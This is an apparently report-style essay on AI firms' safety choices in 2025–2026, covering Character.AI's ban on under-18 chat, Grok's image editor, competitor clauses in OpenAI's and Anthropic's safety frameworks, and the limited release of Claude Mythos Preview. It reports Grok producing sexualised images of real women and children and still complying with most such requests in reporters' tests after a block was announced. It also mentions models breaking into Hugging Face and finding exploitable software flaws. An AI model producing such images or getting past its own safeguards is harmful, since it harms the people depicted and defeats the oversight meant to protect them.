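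Under-18s could still use the platform to make videos and other content, according to MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025). The main replacement for chat was Stories, in which a teenager picks two or three characters, a genre and a premise, then makes choices as an illustrated plot unfolds. Stories keeps the characters but gives teenagers much less opportunity to confide in one, so it was probably a poor substitute for those who valued the conversation most.

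Character.AI said that fewer than 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users had given an age under 18. That is up to about 2 million people, but the true number of minors may be higher because some children lie about their age.

To identify minors, Character.AI built a model that estimates age partly from the characters a person chooses, according to TechYes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. It also uses conversations and other behaviour on the platform (Edwards, 2025, *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*). An outside company, Persona, provides further age verification (Particle.news, *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Minors by Nov. 25*).

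Any system that estimates users' ages will miss some minors and wrongly flag some adults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 million of 20 million users are under 18, and that the model catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of adults. It would miss 200,000 minors, and 360,000 adults would have to prove their age. Character.AI could catch more minors by making the model stricter, but that would annoy more paying adults. Commercial pressure can therefore weaken a ban even after a company has announced it.

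There is little public evidence on what happened to the teenagers after the ban. The *Journal* reported in November 2025 that some were tearfully saying goodbye to their characters, so the ban distressed at least some of them. But such stories do not show how common the distress was, how long it lasted, or how many teenagers evaded the age checks or moved to a less careful competitor. Without that information, it is hard to say how much safer the ban made them.

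### What moved the two companies

Press scrutiny directly prompted Meta to change its content rules. The company deleted the passages about romance with children within weeks of hearing from Reuters. Its motives for the later suspension are less clear, because by January 2026 it was also facing a trial and pressure from Congress, and had promised to introduce parental controls.

Character.AI gave a partial explanation in its announcement, citing news reports and regulators' questions about how open-ended chat affects teenagers even when content filters work. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, had demanded information from Character.AI, Meta and five other companies. The day before the announcement, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Garcia's lawsuit, by then a year old, had led to smaller changes but not to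 a ban.

The ban was probably good business as well. Character.AI expected to be earning revenue at a rate of about $50 million a year by the end of 2025. If under-18s were 10% of its users and brought in as much money per person as adults, they would account for about $5 million of that, though teenagers probably spend less than adults. A single lawsuit over a child's death could cost more. The company did risk losing future adult customers, but a firm concerned only with profit might well have made the same decision.

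## Grok's image editing: a feature restricted in steps

Meta and Character.AI each closed a product to a whole group of users. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, instead kept Grok's image editor running and restricted it several times in January 2026, after people had used the chatbot to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. The restrictions often came within days of new government action. No court is known to have made xAI publish its messages about these decisions, so the evidence of motive comes mostly from insiders' accounts and the company's actions.

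### How the feature worked inside X

xAI has owned the social network X since March 2025. An X user could reply to someone's photograph, tag Grok's account and write "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture as a public reply. People had made such requests since at least May 2025. They became common after xAI rolled out new picture-editing tools in late December, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*. The tools were free at first, with daily limits, as The Edge Singapore reported.

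Apps that digitally undress people had existed for years, but their users had to find one, upload a photograph and share the result somewhere else. X already hosted the photographs, and the law firm CMS noted that building Grok into X gave it a much wider audience. Each reply also promoted the feature, because other users saw the result along with the request, which they could copy.

Grok's image editing was useful for harassment because the woman in the photograph could also see the result. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who is suing xAI, says users made sexualised fakes of her after she criticised Musk and Grok, according to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026).

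### How many images Grok made

The highest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted on X between 29 December and 8 January. About 65% were sexualised, which scales up to 3 million. In the sample, 101 images appeared to show sexualised children, which scales up to about 23,000. Because the sample contained only 101 such images, the true figure could differ from this estimate by chance alone, and could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

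*The New York Times* counted 4.4 million images over nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. A third analysis covered 24 hours on 5 and 6 January and found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour. The three estimates work out to about 270,000, 200,000 and 160,000 images a day, which are fairly close given that they cover different days and use different definitions.

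All of these totals include pictures of people in swimwear, and a finished picture does not show whether its subject was real or had consented. Euronews (2026) therefore went beyond the evidence when it wrote that Grok generated "millions of non-consensual sexually explicit images". *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) similarly describes the 23,000 as a minimum number of child sexual abuse images, but the figure is an estimate of sexualised images that appear to show children. Even a tenth of the highest total, however, would be 300,000 images in eleven days.

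Two smaller counts are less useful for measuring the total. Reuters watched public requests for ten minutes on 2 January and counted 102 attempts to put women in bikinis, some of which may not have produced an image. The Paris non-profit AI Forensics examined about 800 items from Grok's separate website and app, where the content was more graphic, and judged that almost 10% showed very young-looking people in sexual activity. It could examine only the items it had recovered, so that share may not be typical.

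### The evidence of a commercial motive

xAI had strong reasons to want more users. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion. It also advertised its permissiveness, launching a "spicy" mode for Grok's image and video generator that year.

In February 2026, *The Washington Post* reported that Musk had pushed staff to make Grok more popular and had promoted a measure of how many seconds people spent using it. It also reported that xAI loosened its rules on sexual material despite internal warnings. In January, CNN had reported, citing an insider, that Musk was unhappy about limits on the image generator shortly before the scandal, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had left around the same time.

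xAI's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents cited by the *Post*. Vergnolle contrasts this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. That ratio means little, because X has separate staff who moderate posts. But two or three people could hardly have tested an image editor thoroughly along with everything else xAI released. X's risk assessments are better evidence of neglect. European law requires X to publish them every year, and Vergnolle found that none of the three published so far mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

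Asato's lawyers found that Grok's instructions forbade it to help with crimes but put no limits on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. They call this a deliberate choice by xAI. *Le Monde* reported in March that French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value. That is a large claim, because the scandal brought investigations on several continents.

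xAI answered many journalists with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". Musk wrote on 14 January that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, "Literally zero." This did not answer the complaint that Grok had put children in bikinis and transparent clothes. He also blamed users who tricked the chatbot. On staffing, he argued in February that safety was everyone's job at his companies and did not need a separate department. That can work where engineers have the time and authority to stop a release, but xAI has not shown that its engineers did.

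Musk has long objected to rules on online speech, and has criticised Britain's as censorship, so he might have wanted a permissive chatbot even if it earned nothing. His opinions and xAI's commercial interests both favoured looser rules, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered. Competition probably worked differently here than in the cases of hurried testing. Rival chatbots refused the same kind of request when Reuters later tested them. xAI was offering something its competitors would not, and a firm with fewer users has more reason to do that.

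### Four steps between January and March

French ministers reported Grok's output to prosecutors on 2 January. X first responded by warning users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would be punished as if they had uploaded it. The image editor stayed available. News outlets also quoted an admission of "lapses in safeguards", but Grok generated the text, so it was not a company statement.

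Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January (Ofcom, 2026). PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that traces child abuse material, then found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that seemed to come from Grok, and that the government told Ofcom to consider measures up to an effective ban on X.

On 9 January Grok began to refuse public requests from anyone who did not pay, and invited them to subscribe. The reasoning, according to Fortune (2026), was that X holds subscribers' card details and could in theory identify those who misused the tool. But Belanger (2026) reported in *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing* that people could still alter pictures with X's "Edit image" button without the $8 subscription. TechSpot noted that the standalone Grok app also remained open to free users. The British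 government complained that X had turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia did so the next day. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on the 14th. Later that day X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing "such as bikinis", even for paying users. Creating any image through that account remained limited to subscribers.

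Some of the new limits depended on the user's country. X said it would block people from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where this was illegal. Musk added that under American standards Grok could show imaginary adults partially nude, but that the rules would differ elsewhere. The changes did not cover Grok's built-in assistant on X, according to a Politico report summarised in BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026).

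By 19 March xAI had restricted the image generator on Grok's own website and app to subscribers. Government pressure is a less convincing explanation for this step. The European Commission had opened an investigation in January and French police had searched X's Paris offices in February, but no new official demand is known from just before the change. Generating images is expensive, so xAI may have wanted to cut costs or sell subscriptions.

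### Tests of the restrictions

In the most informative test, nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month. The results show that the block was easy to get past two weeks after X announced it. The rates do not measure how often Grok complied with ordinary users, because the reporters chose their own prompts.

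Reuters also found that Grok's public account was posting fewer sexualised images than before. The restrictions therefore worked much better against public display than against private generation. This helped the people in the photographs, since strangers were less likely to see the fakes, but a user could still make one privately and post it by hand. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation in June found sexualised deepfakes of famous women still on Grok's platform.

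### What the governments achieved

| Authority | Action in 2026 | Latest known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok, 10 January | Restored access on 1 February |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok, 11 January | Restored access on 23 January, after new safeguards |
| Philippines | Blocked Grok, 16 January | Restored access on 21 January, after xAI promised to remove some tools |
| Britain (Ofcom) | Investigated X from 12 January | Open; no provisional finding by mid-October |
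| California | Investigated xAI from 14 January | No result known |
| European Commission | Investigated X from 26 January | Undecided in early December |
| France | Searched X's offices, 3 February | Inquiry continued after Musk missed a hearing in April |
| Canada (privacy commissioner) | Investigated Grok's image tools | Found in June that Grok had broken privacy law |

The three national blocks lasted between five and 22 days, and two of them ended with specific concessions. The investigations have taken far longer, partly because the authorities must prove a breach and hear the company's defence. Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it dropped the part of its case about protecting children from pornography in October, after X fixed an age-check fault unrelated to the Grok reports. It is still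 examining whether X met its duties on illegal content, including intimate images made without consent.

The law also covered X more fully than Grok. Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, as Digital Policy Alert records. Similarly, the European Union's Digital Services Act applies to Grok as part of X but not to separate undressing apps, as Tech Policy Press explained. So these regulators had most power over the public replies, which X restricted first, and less over the standalone app. xAI may have chosen that order for this reason, but the public replies were also causing the most visible harm.

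### Why xAI kept the feature

xAI could have suspended all editing of pictures of people, as Google did with Gemini's pictures of people in 2024. That would have been simple and reliable. A narrower block requires software to judge whether a person is real and whether their clothing is revealing, and neither the software nor the company can check whether the person agreed.

xAI has not explained in any detail why it chose the harder course, but the choice preserved a good deal. On the *Times*'s estimate, up to 59% of the images Grok posted in those nine days, or about 2.6 million, were not sexualised images of women. Many of those were presumably harmless jokes and edits, and suspending the feature would have ended them too. xAI also kept a reason for people to subscribe, and a reputation for allowing adult material that its rivals refuse.

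A company that believed its filters would work could have made the same choice in good faith. The Reuters tests weakened that defence. By early February xAI had public evidence that the filters were failing, but it did not suspend the feature while it repaired them, and most of the resulting harm fell on the people in the photographs.

### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

In January, members of the European Parliament cited Grok in calling for a ban on AI "nudify" apps. EU lawmakers agreed on a ban in May, as an amendment to the AI Act, and it began to apply on 2 December 2026. According to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026), the ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, unless that person has explicitly consented.

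The ban applies to general tools as well as those built for undressing people. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), a company may not sell a system in the EU without reasonable measures to prevent such content. xAI therefore cannot defend a poorly protected image editor just by blaming its users, but it can restrict the editor instead of removing it if the safeguards are adequate. The ban may not cover much of what happened in January, because a picture of someone in an ordinary bikini does not obviously show intimate parts. X's own rule is broader because it applies to "revealing clothing".

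National authorities enforce most of the ban, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's annual turnover, according to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*. On the ban's first afternoon, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still online in the EU, according to research reported in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had drawn more than six million visits from the EU in October. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. Her complaint about enforcement is fair, since the Commission had still not decided its case against X eleven months after the scandal. But the new ban does fill a gap, because the Digital Services Act does not cover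 the separate apps.

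## Safety commitments rewritten with rivals in mind

The EU's ban limits what xAI may sell, but for more serious dangers, such as help with biological weapons, the detailed limits on frontier models come mainly from safety frameworks that the developers write and can revise themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised theirs so that the safeguards they require of themselves depend partly on what their rivals do. These written revisions are more direct evidence that competition affects safety rules than anything known about a single release date.

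### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, barred the company from releasing a model still rated above "medium" risk after safeguards were added, and from further developing one still rated above "high". The April 2025 revision, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), instead has two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could create a new kind of threat, and needs adequate safeguards during development too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside comparison, found the new structure more sensible but judged that the text "isn't much of a commitment", because it does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work.

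*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also says that OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

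These are real conditions, but OpenAI alone decides whether it has met them. Staying more protective than a rival is a weak requirement if the rival has almost no safeguards. The condition on overall risk matters most, but it may be easiest to meet when a dangerous model is already in public use, because another one might seem to add little risk.

OpenAI is not known to have used the clause, and doing so would require an announcement. But the framework also allows rivals to influence a decision through ordinary reviews. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models and the safeguards on them. This needs no special announcement, so outsiders could easily miss it.

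In August 2026, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described this as a rewrite in progress. The changes OpenAI had already made were stricter and used a lot of computing power. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much as the activity being monitored. The post did not mention the competitor clause.

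OpenAI is not known to have published the new framework by early December. In September it still used the existing thresholds to rate GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Path to Astra*. In November it described its safeguards in a separate post, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The competitor clause therefore appears to remain in force. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level first.

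### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made a stronger promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, with stricter protections at each higher level. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its ability to build more capable models grew faster than its ability to protect them, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement prepared for the British government's work on AI safety, Anthropic called the commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

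Anthropic's 2023 policy explicitly barred the company from lowering a model's safety level because other companies' models were just as dangerous. It could lower the level if, for example, society's defences against biological attack improved. The policy allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe, but even then Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

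By May 2025 Anthropic had added a broader exception in a footnote. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its requirements, because its own contribution to the danger would be small. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Unlike OpenAI's clause, the footnote did not require Anthropic to stay more protective than the rival. The main text still required it to pause training if its security was not ready for a more capable model.

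### The conditions that replaced the promise

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy on 24 February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. The policy also replaces the promise to pause with three commitments, set out in an appendix.

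| Situation | Evidence required | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
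| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could add it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first two commitments do not cover the situation a competitive market seems most likely to produce, in which a careless rival is close behind. In that situation, Anthropic has no duty to delay. In April it added that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases outside the commitments, which leaves the decision to its judgement.

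The threshold for a "highly capable" model is also high. Either Anthropic's models must be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress must speed up to about twice its previous rate, probably because AI is doing the research. In July Anthropic clarified that the second test would not be met if the overall rate of progress stayed constant, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that such a trend need not accelerate further. AI could therefore already be responsible for much of the progress without triggering the duty to delay.

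Anthropic kept some commitments that don't depend on rivals, notably to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It must also now publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make its own less important, the board and the trust that elects most of the directors must approve the report. The old policy had no equivalent check on that argument. The revision requires more disclosure than the old policy, though its rules on when Anthropic must stop are weaker.

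### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, tests had not shown clearly when a model became dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

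Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave a franker account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of its models reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much, and he did not think Anthropic should do that while others continued. He wanted the "most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain", because burdensome rules with small benefits would turn people against safety work.

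Karnofsky also argued that the old promise had distorted Anthropic's assessment of its own models. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes him describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. This is a good argument against rigid thresholds, but the new policy may only shift the pressure to a different judgement. A company that wants to continue can now persuade itself that it has lost its lead, which is about as hard for outsiders to check as whether a model is dangerous.

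Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not adopt similar ones. The first point is correct, but the second is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text, whose only exception of this kind was for an extreme emergency. Karnofsky did accept that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself.

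Competition was one reason for the change. In an interview with *Time* that Gallagher cites, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made no sense to make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also gave up the old promise partly because its leaders thought it might soon require them to pause. It had never done so before, so the rewrite does not show that Anthropic released any particular model too soon.

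### Google DeepMind's wording and disputes over interpretation

Google DeepMind used similar wording before OpenAI did. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do society little good unless every relevant developer adopted them. It warned that Google's own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This wording is vaguer than OpenAI's clause because it gives no test for when rivals have fallen short.

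A company can also weaken a rule by interpreting it loosely. Gallagher, who writes about the findings of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety policies, gives an example from February 2026. Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, then that Google had run more tests and found the update safe, but Google did not publish those tests at the time. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

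OpenAI had a similar dispute that month over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for cybersecurity. Before such a model is used on a large scale inside the company, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The framework's description of the danger mentions such independence, which gives this reading some support, but the requirement itself does not include that condition. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both rejected OpenAI's reading, but no outside body could settle the question before release.

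### Whether a lone pause helps

Anthropic argues against pausing alone because the public faces the combined risk from all developers. In its view, if only the careful developers stopped, careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their influence on policy and the advanced models they need for safety research. There is some evidence that rivals do step in when one developer holds back. In early 2026, the US Defense Department stopped using Anthropic's models because the company had refused certain military uses. Axios reported that within hours OpenAI had announced a deal for classified networks.

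The objection is that if every company reasons like this, the least careful one sets the safety standard for all of them. Gallagher quotes a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient", because investors would not tolerate rules that reduced their returns.

An example with invented numbers tests both arguments. Suppose criminals try to misuse AI models 900 times a day, with the attempts split evenly among three firms. Firm A blocks 90% of the attempts on its model, firm B blocks 60% and firm C blocks 20%. The table shows how many succeed.

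| What the firms do | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All keep their own safeguards | 30 | 120 | 240 | 390 |
| A pauses and its users move evenly to B and C | 0 | 180 | 360 | 540 |
| A lowers its safeguards to 25%, just above C | 225 | 120 | 240 | 585 |
| A and B both match C | 240 | 240 | 240 | 720 |

Anthropic is right that a lone pause makes things worse here, but matching the least careful firm is worse still. The argument against pausing therefore supports careful firms staying in the market with strong safeguards, but does not justify weakening those safeguards.

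The result changes if criminals know which model is weakest, because all 900 then use firm C's and 720 succeed whatever A and B do. A and B could lower their safeguards without adding to the harm, which is the reasoning behind OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's former footnote. Lowering them could still lead to deaths later. If a new law then forced C to block 90%, the criminals would move to B, and 360 would succeed if B had kept its old safeguards. If A and B had both lowered theirs to C's original level, 720 would still succeed.

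Firm A's move in the table raises the total from 390 to 585, so OpenAI's condition on overall risk would forbid it. The condition would permit the move if all the criminals were already using C. The decision therefore depends on where criminals would go, which no company knows with much confidence.

Rivals' behaviour is a much weaker reason to relax safeguards against accidents than safeguards against misuse, because a rival's carelessness does not make a company's own accidents any less harmful. Suppose each firm has a 1% chance a year of losing control of a dangerous model if its safeguards are strong, and 5% if they are weak. With two careful firms and one careless one, the chance of at least one such accident in a year is about 7%. If all three are careless, it is about 14%.

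The table also leaves out any response by B and C to firm A's pause. In Gan's model of three developers, rivals also slow down, but by less than the firm that pauses. A pause might also worry governments enough to make them act, but Karnofsky thought that one made before the evidence of danger was convincing would look like a false alarm. If each firm instead promised to match careful rivals, as Anthropic now does, high standards could last once all three had reached them, but reaching them would require trust or a law.

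Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, blames the companies for the lack of such a law. He told Axios that they had stalled regulation for years when they could have pushed to make their voluntary commitments binding. His criticism is fair to the industry but less fair to Anthropic, which endorsed California's law on safety frameworks.

### What state laws make enforceable

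That law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and bars them from making materially false statements about whether they do. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace. A public court case is probably the greater deterrent.

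New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

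These laws can hold a company to what it has published, but the company chooses most of the content. Under SB 53, a developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It does not need a regulator's permission, so it can raise a danger threshold, drop a safeguard or add a competitor clause if it explains why. Anthropic's rules require only that its board approve a change after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, though most of the later changes were small.

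Companies can also keep their most demanding promises out of the document that the law covers. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher found this framework much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic describes as voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published a similar document in May, the Frontier Governance Framework, and noted that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. The promises about when to pause and how to respond to rivals are in the voluntary documents, so a company that broke one would not necessarily violate SB 53. A regulator might still argue that the company had misled the public.

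Audits will help only to the extent that the commitments they check are demanding. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with its legal framework, because the company designed it to be easy to follow. Gallagher would prefer an independent body to write the standards, as in American accounting. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, sees SB 53's lack of prescribed standards as arguably a strength, because AI changes too fast for lawmakers to specify the best safeguards. He may be right about the technical details, but a law could leave those to the companies and still require a regulator's approval before they weaken a published commitment.

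## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra: releases that were held back

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each held back their most capable model because of what hackers might do with it. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but offered it only to selected organisations. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra by several weeks that summer. Because both companies accepted costs by waiting, their decisions are among the best evidence for the view that developers sometimes put safety ahead of revenue, though both also had business reasons for caution.

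### Why Anthropic limited Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model whose coding skill also makes it good at finding security flaws and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to find and fix such flaws before attackers had a model this capable.

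On 7 April Anthropic announced that it had no plans for a general release of Claude Mythos Preview. It gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work. In June it added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, across more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

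Anthropic's own rules did not require it to hold back Claude Mythos Preview. The company wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026) that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it judged catastrophic risk to be low. Compared with a delay that a rule compels, a voluntary limit is better evidence that a company is willing to accept costs, but it is also easier to abandon.

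Anthropic partly lifted the limit nine weeks later. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards good enough for a general release of such capabilities. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. A product manager told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). Perhaps Anthropic had decided to accept safeguards that also blocked harmless requests. Outsiders cannot tell how much the safeguards improved in that week and how much the company's standard changed.

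### What the limit cost and earned

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg in June that withholding Mythos had hurt the company commercially, according to a summary of the interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He estimated that an earlier decision to cut off customers in China had cost several hundred million dollars, but gave no figure for Mythos.

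Anthropic's accounts show no obvious loss from withholding Mythos. The company's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, although it withheld the model for most of the second. Revenue might have grown even faster with Mythos on general sale, but only if Anthropic had enough computing power to run it. The interviewer, Emily Chang, mentioned reports of strained servers and customers running out of tokens. Amodei denied having bought too little computing power "by any reasonable standard". If capacity was short, though, selling Mythos widely would have taken computing power from Anthropic's other models, so withholding it cost the company less than it appears.

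The direct costs were small. Anthropic promised its partners up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. At full price, the free use was worth less than 1% of one quarter's revenue. Once it ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so the programme also introduced an expensive product to very large customers. Four of the eleven named partners, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, were among Anthropic's biggest backers, although any reasonable list of companies that run critical software would include them.

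The announcement also brought Anthropic much attention. In Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the analyst Ben Thompson sympathises with cynics who call such warnings marketing, but he accepts that a cautious release may have been justified and thinks Anthropic's leaders believe what they say. He complains that their safety decisions so regularly benefit the business. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it cannot show whether Anthropic would have made the same decision if it had lost money by it. Fortune (2026) objected instead that a private company was in effect choosing who could use one of the most advanced models.

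### How dangerous Mythos Preview was

The marketing explanation would be more convincing if Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined the public evidence. It considered the skill of finding flaws separately from the skill of exploiting them.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks of the ability to exploit flaws into one index. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Some sceptics relied on results from an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or on tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum, when they argued that the two models were equally capable and that GPT-5.5 had gone on general sale without a disaster.

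The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme had paid for far more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

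Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company's network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in three of ten attempts. The institute said in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the simulated one had no active defenders.

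Anthropic's caution was therefore reasonable, though the evidence for part of its claim is thin. A limited release gives defenders a head start only if they use it, and the results are mixed. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic acknowledged that checking and repairing them had become the bottleneck.

### The breach of Hugging Face

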